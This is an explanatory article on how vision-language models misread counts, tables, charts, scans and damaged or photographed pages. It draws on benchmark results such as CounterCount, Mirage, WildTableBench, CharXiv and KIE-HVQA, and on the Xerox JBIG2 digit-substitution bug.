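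Scores on this test have since improved a great deal, but unevenly. An undated table in ByteDance's *Seed2.0* lists 77.4% for the company's own Seed2.0 Pro, 50.6% for Gemini 3 Pro, 28% for GPT-5.2 and 21.4% for Claude Opus 4.5.

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) is a larger and more careful version, with 554 pairs of pictures that differ only in the number of some part, such as a rabbit's ears or a car's wheels. Sixteen models averaged 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on the normal pictures, with 96.9%, but fell to 47.5% on the altered ones. The open model Gemma 4 31B did better than Claude on the altered pictures, with 64.6%.

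People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, based on the majority vote of 25 people per picture. A single person would probably score somewhat lower, but the altered pictures were clearly not hard to see. Of the models' wrong answers, 77% gave exactly the usual count, whereas errors from poor counting alone would have spread over many numbers.

Models gave the usual count more often when the researchers removed a part (64% to 67% of the time) than when they added one (22% to 36%). A model can easily overlook a missing leg because only background remains in its place, while an extra leg visibly contradicts the expected count.

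Several experiments suggest that the models had the visual evidence but underused it. Vo and colleagues trained a probe on the output of vision encoders, and it scored 95.26% on the leg-counting task. Alzahrani and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B gave the counted parts 35.2% more attention when it answered correctly. Increasing attention to those parts raised accuracy by an average of 3.3 points across the open models. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question barely changed the results, so recognising the picture was enough to trigger the expectation.

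Telling the models that some images were altered and that they should count just what they saw raised their average score on altered pictures only slightly, from 49.5% to 53.8%. These tests ran with reasoning switched off, but switching it on in four open models added only 3.8 points. The study did not include GPT-6 Astra, which may do better.

These findings all concern pictures where there is a strong convention to violate. Models averaged 20% accuracy on altered insects and other bugs but 82% on housing, where they gave the usual count only 9% of the time. Buildings vary more than beetles do, so an ordinary floor plan may provoke fewer errors of this kind than a standard machine with one part missing, though neither study tested technical drawings.

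### Answers with no image at all

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions about images without attaching any. A typical question was what kind of fracture a chest X-ray showed. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described details of the missing images more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added instructions like those developers commonly use in tests, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

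So if the hotel guest's photograph of the plan fails to upload, the chatbot may still say there is a staircase at the end of the corridor. The guest has no reason to suspect that the model never received the photograph.

The researchers also ran six standard benchmarks without their images, and four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. These figures overstate the problem, because guessing alone earns a good part of a multiple-choice score. On MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level questions, GPT-5.1 scored 76.0% with images and about 48% without. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the model kept about 45% of its lead over guessing without the images, which is still a lot for a test of visual understanding.

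Models can also answer correctly without the image partly because they learn how tests are written. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model, which had never processed an X-ray, on the questions and answers of a chest X-ray benchmark. It beat the leading multimodal models on new questions from the same benchmark and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, offer an explanation of why ordinary training leaves this behaviour in place. Training reduces a loss, which is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. They compare the best possible model that uses the image with the best possible model that ignores it:

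$$L_{\text{ignores image}} - L_{\text{uses image}} = H(A\mid Q) - H(A\mid Q,V) = I(A;V\mid Q)$$

$H(A\mid Q)$ is the uncertainty about the answer $A$ given only the question $Q$, and $H(A\mid Q,V)$ is the uncertainty that remains given the image $V$ as well. The difference, $I$, is the information the image adds.

In the valve example, suppose that a clear image always settles the label. Ignoring the image then adds an average of only 0.08 bits per label to the training loss if labels split 99 to 1, compared with 1 bit if they split evenly. Training therefore does little to make a model check the image when one answer is nearly always right, though the small difference in loss may still be enough for it to learn to do so.

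Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so models are not trained to decline. Ahmed and colleagues added such examples to the training of ten models. Before this, the models answered as if they had valid evidence in 45% to 88% of cases where the image was blank or wrong. Afterwards, they did so in 3% to 18% of cases, but they also sometimes declined when the image was fine. Across four training runs of the same model, this happened with 3.5% to 25.0% of valid images.

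The remaining errors came mainly from images that were of the expected type but weren't the ones the questions were about. For example, someone might ask about a pump but upload the drawing of the neighbouring unit, which looks right and also shows pumps.

### When expectation helps

When a label is illegible, its pixels fit every reading about equally well. The likelihood ratio between any two readings is then close to 1, so the answer has to come from the prior. The prior can be enough. If a stain covers one letter of "EMERG_NCY EXIT", only one English word fits, and a model that uses its knowledge of English to fill in the E will do better than one that doesn't.

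The experiments on signs give some indirect support. When Liu and colleagues replaced parts of the final layer's output outright with output from the layer that attended most to the text, the model invented fewer words but scored substantially lower on ordinary text. The replacement may have removed useful expectations along with the harmful ones, although such a crude intervention could also have damaged the model in other ways.

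A model can rarely use its knowledge of ordinary language to work out a missing digit. If a stain covers one digit of a valve number, a 3 is as plausible as an 8, and a model that fills it in is guessing. Filling in missing text can also produce whole invented passages when a scan is damaged. Even a good guess is safe only if the reply makes clear which part the model inferred, so that the reader can check it.

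Answering from expectation does the most harm when a page departs from the usual pattern in a detail that matters. A model might label a storeroom on a floor plan as a staircase because a staircase is normally there. An equipment drawing might leave out a bypass valve that a contractor has removed. If the model recognises a standard pump arrangement and includes the valve in its answer anyway, a technician could plan the job around a valve that no longer exists.

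Average accuracy can hide this. A model that labels every valve normally open without using the image would score 99% on the 1,000 valves above but mislabel all ten that are normally closed.

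## Reading values from tables and charts

When a model gives the wrong number from a table, it has often taken that number from a neighbouring row or column. The wrong number therefore has a plausible size and usually the right unit.

### From the question to the cell

Suppose a technician photographs the invented table below and asks how tightly to fasten a dry M16 bolt. A single heading, "Torque (N·m)", spans both columns of numbers. According to a footnote, the starred value falls to 150 for stainless steel.

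| Bolt | Torque (N·m), dry | Torque (N·m), oiled |
|---|---|---|
| M10 | 50 | 38 |
| M12 | 85 | 64 |
| M14 | 135 | 101 |
| M16 | 210* | 158 |
| M18 | 300 | 225 |
| M20 | 425 | 319 |

The model first has to identify the table's rows and columns. Many tables have no ruled lines, so only white space shows where a row ends. If one entry runs over two lines, the model may read it as two rows, and every row below is then off by one.

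The model also has to match the headers to the columns. "Dry" and "oiled" share a merged heading, and a model that swaps them gives 158, a quarter too low. It then has to find the right row among M14, M16 and M18, whose labels differ by one character. Being off by one row gives 135 or 300.

When a model reads a table cell, the smallest marks are the easiest to miss. Recent Claude models receive 2.5 mm letters from an A1 sheet at a height of 6.8 pixels, and a decimal point in lettering that size is about one pixel across. A model that misses the decimal point reads 21.0 as 210, and one that misses a minus sign reads a lower temperature limit of −20 °C as 20 °C.

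The cell contains only "210*", so the model has to add the unit, N·m, from the heading and the exception from the footnote. If it answers "210 lb·ft", the technician applies 285 N·m, 36% too much. If it leaves out the footnote, the answer is right for ordinary steel but 40% too high for stainless.

*MERIT* (2026) scores several of these steps separately. Its tasks include counting rows and columns, identifying merged cells, locating a cell, and extracting a whole row or column. *TABVERSE* (2026) also tests structure separately from answers and presents the same tables as text and as images. None of *MERIT*'s six structure tasks covers units or footnotes, so a model could pass them all and still omit the exception for stainless steel.

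### Tables from forums and websites

For *WildTableBench*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) wrote 928 questions about 402 screenshots, scans and photographs of tables that people had posted online. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest of the 21 models at 67.9%, followed by Kimi K2.5 at 49.9%. GPT-5.2 scored 46.6% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 45.7%. Newer models have since replaced these, and the researchers favoured difficult questions, so the scores are a poor guide to how often a simple lookup fails today, and the types of error are more informative.

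For nearly every model, most errors came from looking in the wrong place or misreading the right cell, and fewer came from faulty reasoning or misunderstood questions. *CoReTab* (2026) reports a similar split among 100 wrong answers to table questions. Of these, 72 came from extracting cells, mainly because of small text in large tables or awkward layouts, and 22 came from faulty arithmetic logic. The count of 72 does not distinguish between reading the wrong cell and misreading the right one.

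Huang and colleagues also ran 2,489 lookups on 50 spreadsheet images. Models did best near the top left corner and worse further down and to the right, though several improved slightly at the bottom edge. This pattern is consistent with models finding a cell partly by counting from an edge, since a longer count allows more errors.

The evidence on matching headers is weaker. Gemini 3 Pro scored 71.4% on questions that gave a cell's address, such as E5, but 46.7% on a group that mostly gave a row label and a column label. That group had only about 30 questions, some of them about counting, and Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher on it than on the address questions.

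Models probably read tables more accurately when given text instead of an image. OfficeQA Pro is a set of 133 questions about tables in old US Treasury bulletins. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 66.2% with extracted text in Anthropic's own test. It scored 48.1% when Databricks, which created the benchmark, gave it the pages as images. The two tests also differed in other ways, so the use of images may not explain the whole gap. Models can still misread tables in text form, and *MMTU* (2025) lists misaligned rows and columns among their typical errors.

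### Forty cells and a shifted row

Small error rates add up when a model copies out a table. If a model reads each cell with 99% accuracy and its errors are independent, it will copy a 40-cell table without a mistake about 67% of the time ($0.99^{40} \approx 0.67$). To get the whole table right 99% of the time, it would need 99.975% accuracy per cell, or about one error in 4,000 cells.

But errors in reading a table are often not independent. Say the technician asks for the dry torques from M10 to M18, and the model skips one value after M10.

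| Bolt | Torque on the page (N·m) | Torque in the answer (N·m) | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| M10 | 50 | 50 | none |
| M12 | 85 | 135 | 59% |
| M14 | 135 | 210 | 56% |
| M16 | 210 | 300 | 43% |
| M18 | 300 | 425 | 42% |

A single row shift has produced four wrong values. All four are real torques from the table, and they still rise with bolt size, so nothing in the list looks odd. If errors were independent, the chance of a mistake at M14 would still be 1% after a mistake at M12, but after a row shift it is close to 100%.

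The same average accuracy can carry very different risks. If a model reads each cell correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, about a third of 40-cell tables will contain a mistake, usually just one. If the model has the same accuracy but its only errors are shifts that make every cell in a table wrong, 1% of tables will be entirely wrong and the rest will be perfect. Checking a single cell would reveal such a shift but would usually miss an isolated error.

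The results from *WildTableBench* suggest that errors cluster in certain images. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 83.7% of the questions that required one cell and 57.3% of those that required more than 30. If errors were independent, a model with 83.7% accuracy per cell would read 31 cells correctly only 0.4% of the time. The comparison is rough, because a count or a ranking can be right despite a misread cell, and only 43 questions required one cell. But the gap between 0.4% and 57.3% is probably too large for these limitations to explain.

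### Turning a position into a number

A chart often doesn't print the value being asked for. To find a pump's pressure at a given flow, the model has to use the legend to pick the right curve, find the flow on the horizontal axis, go up to the curve and across to the vertical axis, and convert that position into a value.

If a model misreads the legend, it can give an accurate reading for the wrong pump. This mistake is easy to make when two curves have similar colours or dashes. Models can make a related error when they redraw charts as code. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models lose about half their performance* describes charts by Claude 4.5 and GPT-5.1 that looked right but had some data series on the wrong axes. On a chart with pressure on the left axis and efficiency on the right, a pressure curve plotted against the wrong axis would be read as efficiency.

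The last step, interpolation, depends on the scale. Let $t$ be how far a point lies between two gridlines with the values $v_1$ and $v_2$, as a fraction of the distance. The value is then

$$v_{\text{linear}} = v_1 + t(v_2-v_1), \qquad v_{\text{log}} = v_1\left(\frac{v_2}{v_1}\right)^{t}$$

A point halfway between the gridlines for 10 and 100 represents 55 on a linear axis and about 32 on a logarithmic one. A model that overlooked the logarithmic scale would therefore give a value 74% too high, even if it had located the point perfectly. If the gridlines are 50 pixels apart, misplacing the point by one pixel changes the value by almost 5%. Each of Anthropic's visual tokens covers a patch of 28 by 28 pixels, so the distance between the gridlines spans less than two tokens, and the tokens have to preserve where the curve runs inside each patch.

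Surge AI, a company that sells data to AI developers, built the benchmark Chartography from charts that engineers, doctors and other professionals use. Models often chose the right curve but misjudged its position, for example by reading a peak two gridlines too low or placing a location in the neighbouring band of a contour map. They also missed faint features. In one diagram that showed flows as bands of different widths, every model found the largest flow into a sector but missed the three thinner ones beside it. When a model reasoned for longer, it often kept its first wrong reading and calculated correctly from it.

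Reading some charts correctly requires knowing rules that aren't printed on them. In one Chartography task, models must find the size of an apron of loose stone below an outlet pipe, at a flow lower than any plotted for that pipe. Engineers would use the lowest plotted value, but most models extended the curve beyond its plotted range.

The acceptable margin of error depends on the chart. Surge AI had experts set a range of correct answers for each question. The range was 140 to 150 mph for a wind speed on a contour map, but 100 to 101 cm for a child's height on a growth chart. A uniform 5% margin would accept heights that a careful reader could rule out.

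### Where the model loses a plotted point

In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025) studied why models get such positions wrong. The Stanford researchers drew 768 plain scatter plots with one to 16 points. Each point had a unique combination of shape and colour and whole-number coordinates on axes from 0 to 8. Three small open models had to count the points, give coordinates, calculate distances and averages, and find the highest or lowest point.

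All three models always counted a single point correctly but never counted 16 points correctly. When the researchers asked for every point's coordinates, LLaMA-3.2's accuracy fell from 91% on the simplest plots to 20% on crowded ones, while InternVL3's stayed close to perfect.

When the researchers then supplied the true coordinates, LLaMA-3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision improved substantially on most tasks. This means that many of their wrong answers came from misreading the coordinates rather than from bad arithmetic. They still made some mistakes, perhaps because they matched coordinates to the wrong points.

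Tartaglini and colleagues then trained linear probes to find the coordinates in each model's internal vectors. The probes were 100% accurate on the vision encoders of all three models. Inside LLaVA-OneVision's language model, their accuracy dropped sharply and never recovered. In LLaMA-3.2 it rose from layer to layer without reaching the encoder's level, and in InternVL3 it stayed fairly high. The researchers concluded that the main problem occurs when information passes from the encoder to the language model, which fits the 2024 result for overlapping circles.

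The probes scored perfectly, but they only had to choose among a few whole numbers, so the encoder may not preserve positions well enough for reading between gridlines. *On the Perception Bottleneck of VLMs for Chart Understanding* (2025) found problems in both the encoder and the language model. Training on charts made the language model much better at extracting information, but did little about what the encoder had failed to capture.

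The three models in the Stanford experiment also still made errors on very simple charts after training. With 100,000 examples, their scores rose from 54–67% to 78–86%.

Supplying the true coordinates made the models' answers worse when the researchers asked about overall patterns in plots with 16 to 128 points, such as whether two quantities were strongly correlated or which point was an outlier. For these models at least, a list of numbers helped with reading a value but could not replace the picture for questions about the plot's overall shape.

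### CharXiv and 150 new questions

The larger commercial models do much better on ordinary charts. Researchers at Princeton University released CharXiv, now a common test, in June 2024, using 2,323 charts from scientific papers. According to Stanford AIMS Lab, CharXiv's public validation set has 1,000 charts with five questions each. Four are descriptive, such as which labelled tick is lowest on the vertical axis. The fifth needs reasoning, such as estimating the difference between two curves at a given point. In 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 79.6% of all 5,000 questions correctly and GPT-4o answered 77.0%.

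In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.9% on the 1,000 reasoning questions, or 93.5% when it could crop the image and run code. Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* describes a test of all 5,000 questions, graded by a different model, so comparing these scores with Claude Opus 5.5's 96.4% on Mercor's leaderboard does not show how much Claude has improved.

Mercor also wrote 150 held-out questions that are not among the public ones. GPT-5.5 scored 94.6% on the original set and 82.7% on the held-out questions. The table includes more recent results from Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*.

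| Model | Original CharXiv | Mercor's new questions | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 93.4% | 82.7% | 10.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6% | 82.7% | 11.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.1% | 82.9% | 9.2 |
| Qwen 3.8-Max | 94.1% | 82.9% | 11.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 95.8% | 85.1% | 10.7 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 95.3% | 87.1% | 8.2 |

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. With 150 questions, the 95% margin of error around 82.7% is about 6 points, so the true gap for GPT-5.5 could be from about 6 to 18 points. The other models' results aren't independent confirmation, because all the models answered the same 150 questions. Small differences between models mean very little. If Mercor ran each new question three times, as it did with the public ones, 82.7% and 82.9% differ by one answer out of 450.

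Models may have seen the public questions and answers in training. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports this problem with a public coding benchmark, where scores increasingly reflected exposure during training. Practice with the question format could also raise a model's score without it memorising any answers, because CharXiv's descriptive questions follow 19 fixed templates and some expect "Not Applicable" as the answer.

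The new set may also contain a larger share of reasoning questions, and Mercor's leaderboard doesn't give the mix. If GPT-5.5 scores $d$ on public descriptive questions and $r$ on public reasoning questions, then

$$0.8d + 0.2r = 94.6$$

If the new questions are all reasoning questions and no harder than the public ones, the mix of questions would explain the whole gap, with $r = 82.7$ and $d = 97.6$. Those scores are believable, given that Mythos 5 scored 88.9% on reasoning. Because $d$ cannot exceed 100, $r$ must be at least 73, so at least 64% of the new questions would have to be reasoning questions for the mix alone to explain the gap.

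The new questions may instead be harder, or their answer key may have more mistakes. Public CharXiv also has scoring problems. In one of Stanford AIMS Lab's examples, the model Reka-Flash gave an answer that matched the reference answer except for a stray quotation mark in the reference, and the grader marked it wrong. None of the 37 models tested got credit for that question.

Mercor has a commercial interest in the result. It sells data and evaluations, and the page with these scores advertises more than 50,000 tasks for training models. A large gap between public and private tests makes new private tests look more valuable. The scores may still be right, but Mercor's interest is a reason to want to see the question mix and some sample questions.

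Testing a model older than CharXiv would help to distinguish between the explanations. OpenAI released GPT-4o a month before the benchmark, so the original version cannot have trained on it. Exposure would be the most likely explanation for the gap if that version lost almost nothing on the new questions, and a poor one if it also lost about 11 points. Until someone runs such a test, the lower score is the safer guide for a person asking about an unfamiliar chart, because those questions were not in the training data either.

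Even that score may overstate how well models read specialised charts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, no longer lists CharXiv and reports Surge AI's *Chartography*, which tests models on charts that professionals use at work. Fable 5.1 scored 42.6% from the image alone. The best score when the benchmark came out was 45%, but on a later leaderboard Gemini 4 Argon reached 71.6% and GPT-6 Astra 71%. Astra still does better on CharXiv's public questions, at about 96%, and on Mercor's new ones, at 85%.

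## Scanned, blurred and damaged pages

A scanner can change a number before any model receives the page. In July 2013, a German construction company scanned the floor plan of a house on a Xerox office machine. The original labelled the three rooms as 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the scan labelled all three as 14.13, according to Chiang's *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023).

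*Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents* (Kriesel, 2013) describes scans in which the wrong digits were sharp and neatly placed. The error was noticed on a scanned floor plan because one room was labelled about 22 square metres and a much larger room next to it was labelled 14. In a table of costs, a 65 had turned into an 85, which stood out only because such figures normally rise from row to row. One of the machines made the same substitutions every time, so a second scan would have seemed to confirm the wrong areas.

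### How the scanner swapped the digits

The fault was in how the scanner compressed the image, not in OCR, which Kriesel had switched off. The software cut the black-and-white page into small segments, many of them about the size of a character, and grouped those that looked alike. It then stored one picture per group and pasted that picture wherever a member of the group had been. This saves a lot of space, because a page with 200 sixes needs only one picture of a 6.

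Two printed sixes never match pixel for pixel, so the software has to tolerate small differences. In 7-point Arial, which Kriesel tested, a digit is about 14 pixels high at 200 dots per inch, and the stroke that turns a 6 into an 8 takes up only a few pixels. If the software tolerates enough noise to group two smudged sixes, it may put an 8 in the same group, and the scan then shows a crisp 8 where the paper has a 6.

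JBIG2, the image format in these files, can prevent this by also storing the difference between the pasted picture and the original segment, which restores the 6. Kriesel concluded that Xerox had apparently left this step out.

Xerox at first recommended its factory settings. The machines' web interface carried a warning about a stronger compression setting called "normal" that, in Xerox's words, "character substitution errors may occur with some originals". Kriesel then reproduced the fault at the recommended quality setting and a higher resolution than Xerox advised. Another of his posts, *Xerox scanning issue fully confirmed, indeed software bug* (2013), reports that the company acknowledged a bug affecting every compression mode. The bug had been in the software for eight years, and Kriesel estimates that hundreds of thousands of machines had it.

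Xerox (2013) still called substitutions unlikely in normal office documents at factory settings. It said the risk applied to scanning to a file, not to copying. The pages at risk had small type, stray pixels or poor legibility, or had already been scanned several times. Old building plans and equipment drawings often have these problems. The first patches came out later that month, and in March 2015 Germany's information security office banned JBIG2 for archiving.

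The patch does not correct existing files. A multimodal model given the scan of the house today and asked for the size of the second room should answer 14.13 square metres. That answer matches the scan but is wrong about the house, so checking it against the scan will not reveal the error.

### Garbled words and wrong words

Multimodal models also produce clean, plausible errors. The scanner substituted a similar-looking shape without any information about what it meant, whereas a model can substitute text because it is likely, even if it looks quite different from what is on the page.

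Older OCR software mostly recognises characters by their shapes, so its mistakes often produce words that don't exist. Nguyen and Zang (2026), in *Equal CER, Unequal Damage*, give the example of "strategicallv" for "strategically", which any reader can correct. In their tests on English handwriting, 57% of a general multimodal model's letter errors produced another real word, which a spelling checker would miss, compared with 14% expected by chance. Older OCR stayed near chance. On printed English the rates were similar, at 14% for the multimodal model and 18% for the older software.

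The contrast also does not hold for numbers and codes. Nearly any string of digits is a valid number, so older OCR makes silent errors there too. In *Reading or Guessing?* (2026), which compares systems on scans of ancient Greek editions, misread digits account for 64% to 77% of the older systems' word substitutions. Nguyen and Zang's example of an error that cannot be repaired is an agency's acronym, AGFD, misread as ACFD. A misread valve number can also look valid, whichever kind of software reads it.

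Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, tested whether models replace text that is legible but unlikely. They took ordinary web text, altered about 5% of the characters and rendered it as clean pages. In one version they shuffled the inner letters of some words, so that "standard" became "sdanartd". They asked 15 systems to extract the text and counted how often each wrote the original word instead of the scrambled one.

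| System | Scrambled words silently corrected |
|---|---|
| Tesseract and docTR (older OCR) | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.65% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 27.35% |
| olmOCR-2-7B (specialised for OCR) | 58.63% |

An English page in this test has about 600 words, about 44 of them scrambled. At these rates, olmOCR would correct about 26 of the scrambled words and Qwen about 12, and the transcript would not show the changes. Scrambling some words also raised Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on the other words to 7.3 times its rate on an unaltered page.

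Lee and colleagues argue that stronger language priors produce more rewriting. Older OCR's score of zero fits this claim, but the rest of the table doesn't fit it very well. Gemini 3 Flash surely has a stronger language model than a 4-billion-parameter Qwen, yet it corrected nothing, while a model specialised for transcription corrected the most. Rewriting therefore seems to depend on training, and a capable model can avoid it.

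### One wrong digit in 3,000 characters

The usual measure of transcription quality is the character error rate (CER). It counts the edits needed to turn the true text into the transcript and divides them by the length of the true text:

$$\mathrm{CER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}$$

$S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted characters, and $N$ is the number of characters in the true text.

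Suppose a page of maintenance instructions has 3,000 characters and includes the sentence "Do not open drain valve D2 above 3 bar." A transcript gets everything right except that the 3 becomes an 8. Its error rate is

$$\frac{1}{3000}\approx 0.033\%$$

which is excellent by any standard. But if the gauge reads 5 bar, the page forbids the technician to open the valve and the transcript allows it.

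Another transcript of the same page gets the 3 right but contains 30 errors like "strategicallv". It is much safer to use, even though its error rate is 1%, thirty times as high as the first transcript's.

Nguyen and Zang try to fix this by giving each edit a severity $s_i$ between 0 and 1. A language model compares the transcript with the true text and judges how hard it would be for a reader to notice and repair the error. The new score, semCER, is

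$$\mathrm{semCER}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i s_i$$

The wrong pressure should get a severity of 1, since the sentence reads perfectly and is false. The judge gave "strategicallv" 0.25. With those values, the dangerous transcript still scores 0.033%, while the safer one improves only to 0.25%. The dangerous transcript again gets the better score because one edit can never count for more than 1, and because severity measures whether a reader can recover the text, regardless of the consequences if they don't.

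The severities are more useful for ranking individual errors. Nguyen and Zang also collected pairs of transcripts that CER and semCER ranked in opposite order. English readers agreed with semCER on 71% of these pairs and with a simplified CER, which ignores capitals, spaces and punctuation, on 58%. For whole transcripts in general, the simplified CER matched readers' ratings at least as well as semCER did.

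### Microfilm from the Uruguayan dictatorship

*When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, July 2026) examines what such errors look like in real documents. The researchers tested 18 setups on 175 mainly typewritten pages from the Berrutti archive, many of them noisy or partly illegible. The archive holds more than 3 million microfilmed pages, mostly from Uruguay's military dictatorship of 1973 to 1985, and human rights investigators use it as evidence. For privacy, the researchers used only models that run locally, so the results don't cover GPT, Claude or Gemini.

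| System | Median CER | Mean CER |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6, with reasoning | 1.72% | 11.17% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.27% | 10.06% |
| Surya-OCR (specialised multimodal model) | 4.00% | 8.87% |
| docTR (older OCR) | 5.74% | 10.23% |
| Tesseract (older OCR) | 11.86% | 20.92% |

Qwen was the best system on a typical page, but docTR had a slightly lower average error rate. Half of Qwen's pages had an error rate of 1.72% or less, so the other half must have averaged more than 20%. On some pages, models left out whole passages or repeated the same text over and over, often where the page had long rows of dots. These failures are easy to notice. When errors are counted by whole words, however, Qwen had the lower average error rate, at 15.12% compared with 31.43% for docTR.

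Even a 1.72% error rate is high for a page of numbers. If errors fell evenly on all characters, the chance of at least one wrong digit on a page with 60 digits would be $1-0.9828^{60}$, or about 65%.

The errors that change the meaning are harder to spot. Several models filled illegible patches with plausible words, although the prompt told them to write "[ilegible]". Different models wrote different words for the same patch, which suggests the words came from their expectations about such documents. In lists of names, models added people who were not on the page, even when the list was easy to read. They also replaced names of people and countries with others of the same kind, mostly in clearly legible text. In an archive like this one, an invented name could connect someone to an event they had nothing to do with.

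Models also corrected the typists' spelling, but inconsistently. Qwen corrected "avejas" but not "permamentes", so one surviving misspelling doesn't show that the model copied everything faithfully. Surya corrected less, but it often produced an English word when the Spanish text was unclear.

Gardella and colleagues give examples of these errors but don't count them, so the study doesn't establish how common they are. It does show that models with low error rates make them, and that poor image quality doesn't explain all of them.

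### Characters that nobody can read

If a stamp covers two digits of an account number, a careful reader copies the rest and leaves a gap. *Seeing is Believing?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces KIE-HVQA, a test of whether models do the same. Its 400 items are based on documents such as identity cards, invoices, receipts and prescriptions. The researchers blurred or covered the characters needed for the answer, or lowered their contrast. Lee and colleagues' test, by comparison, used scrambled words in which every letter was visible.

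A model must copy every character that a person could still read, including damaged ones, and leave a space for characters that are impossible to read. In one of the researchers' examples, something partly covers the "e" of "Beautiful" and hides the "t" and "i", so the right answer is "Beau ful".

He and colleagues score the clear characters, the damaged characters and the final text separately. Each score rests on the same measure of similarity:

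$$\text{similarity}=1-\frac{\text{edit distance}}{\text{length of the longer text}}$$

The average of the three scores is called hallucination-free accuracy, but the name is misleading because a model can invent characters and still get most of the credit for the final text. A model that writes "Beautiful" in full is two edits away from the right answer and scores 78% on the final text. If a stamp hides two digits of an eight-digit account number and the model invents both, it still scores 75%.

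| Model | Clear characters | Damaged characters | Final text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.78% | 36.13% | 31.74% | 30.21% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.77% | 33.73% | 26.17% | 26.56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.94% | 34.64% | 33.53% | 35.03% |
| The researchers' 7-billion-parameter model | 55.45% | 61.34% | 57.35% | 58.05% |

Invention is probably not the only reason these scores are low. GPT-4o and Claude did worse on the clear characters than on the damaged ones, which would be odd if damage were the main difficulty. The models also had to sort the characters into groups, so they may have lost points for characters they read correctly but sorted badly. The researchers' own model was trained to give this kind of answer, which partly explains its 28-point lead over GPT-4o. The results also list identical figures for two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, almost certainly a copying mistake, so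 small differences deserve little weight.

The training result is still encouraging. He and colleagues rewarded their model for getting all three parts right, including the gaps, and its scores on ordinary text-reading tests hardly changed. So a model can learn to leave out what it can't read without becoming noticeably worse at reading the rest. The commercial models in the comparison date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

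### The same question as text and as an image

Models can answer worse from an image of even a clean page than from the same words as typed text. *Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun and colleagues, March 2026) found that this is mainly because models reason less when a question arrives as an image. The gap varies widely, as some of the paper's results show. In the last column, the model answered from its own transcript of the image.

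| Test and model | Typed text | Image | Transcribed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K), Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.56% | 30.71% | 94.77% |
| School maths (GSM8K), GPT-5.2 | 95.83% | 96.51% | 68.16% |
| General knowledge (MMLU), GPT-5.2 | 92.33% | 90.93% | 86.72% |
| Wikipedia pages (SQuAD), GPT-5.2 | 97.50% | 71.69% | 67.11% |
| Scientific papers (QASPER), GPT-5.2 | 51.92% | 77.25% | not tested |

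The gap ranges from zero to more than 60 points, and it reverses on scientific papers. The researchers suggest that models do well on real PDF pages because their training included many of them. In support of this, models were less accurate when the researchers redrew the passages from the papers and Wikipedia as plain images than they were on the real pages.

Qwen's maths scores show most clearly that misreading was not the main problem. The model scored as well from its own transcript as from typed text, so it must have been able to read nearly everything that mattered. Across the tests, its answers averaged 618 characters for typed text and 32 for images. Sun and colleagues then trained it on its own text-based reasoning paired with images, and its maths score on images rose to 92.72%.

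Across all models and tasks, the correlation between transcription errors and accuracy on images was only 0.238, so they account for about 6% of the variation in accuracy (0.238 squared). That percentage probably understates the importance of transcription errors, because the correlation pools tasks of very different difficulty.

Transcribing first is not a dependable remedy either. It rescued Qwen, but cost GPT-5.2 28 points on the same maths problems.

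### Angled photographs, columns and handwriting

*Real5-OmniDocBench* (2026) tests the same documents under five conditions, from flat scans to photographs taken at an angle. *PaddleOCR-VL-1.5* (2026) reports overall scores for GPT-5.2 and PP-StructureV3, a conventional pipeline of layout analysis and OCR.

| Condition of the page | GPT-5.2 | PP-StructureV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Flat scan | 84.43 | 84.68 |
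| Difficult lighting | 80.88 | 73.38 |
| Photograph of a screen | 76.75 | 66.89 |
| Curved or creased paper | 76.26 | 59.34 |
| Photographed at an angle | 75.00 | 37.98 |

GPT-5.2 and the pipeline score equally on flat scans, but on angled photographs GPT-5.2 loses about 9 points and the pipeline about 47. The pipeline may lose more because errors in one step carry into the next. If it draws the wrong boundaries around a tilted column, the text-recognition step receives pieces of the wrong lines. PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, a small specialised model, scored 91.66 on the angled photographs in its developers' own report, so training can largely solve the problem of tilt.

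Straightening the image also helps. In one comparison in *DocPTBench* (2025), olmOCR2's error score rose from 16.1 on original pages to 27.8 on photographs of them, then fell to 17.5 after software flattened the photographs. Similarly, in the earlier result for sideways pictures, turning the image back restored nearly all of GPT-5.1's accuracy.

These overall scores appear to miss a risk with multi-column pages. Suppose the left column of a notice reads "Before entering, open / the vent" and the right column reads "After leaving, close / the drain", with each slash marking a new line. A model that moves to the wrong column after the first line gives "Before entering, open the drain." This instruction is wrong, even though it is fluent and every word in it appears on the page.

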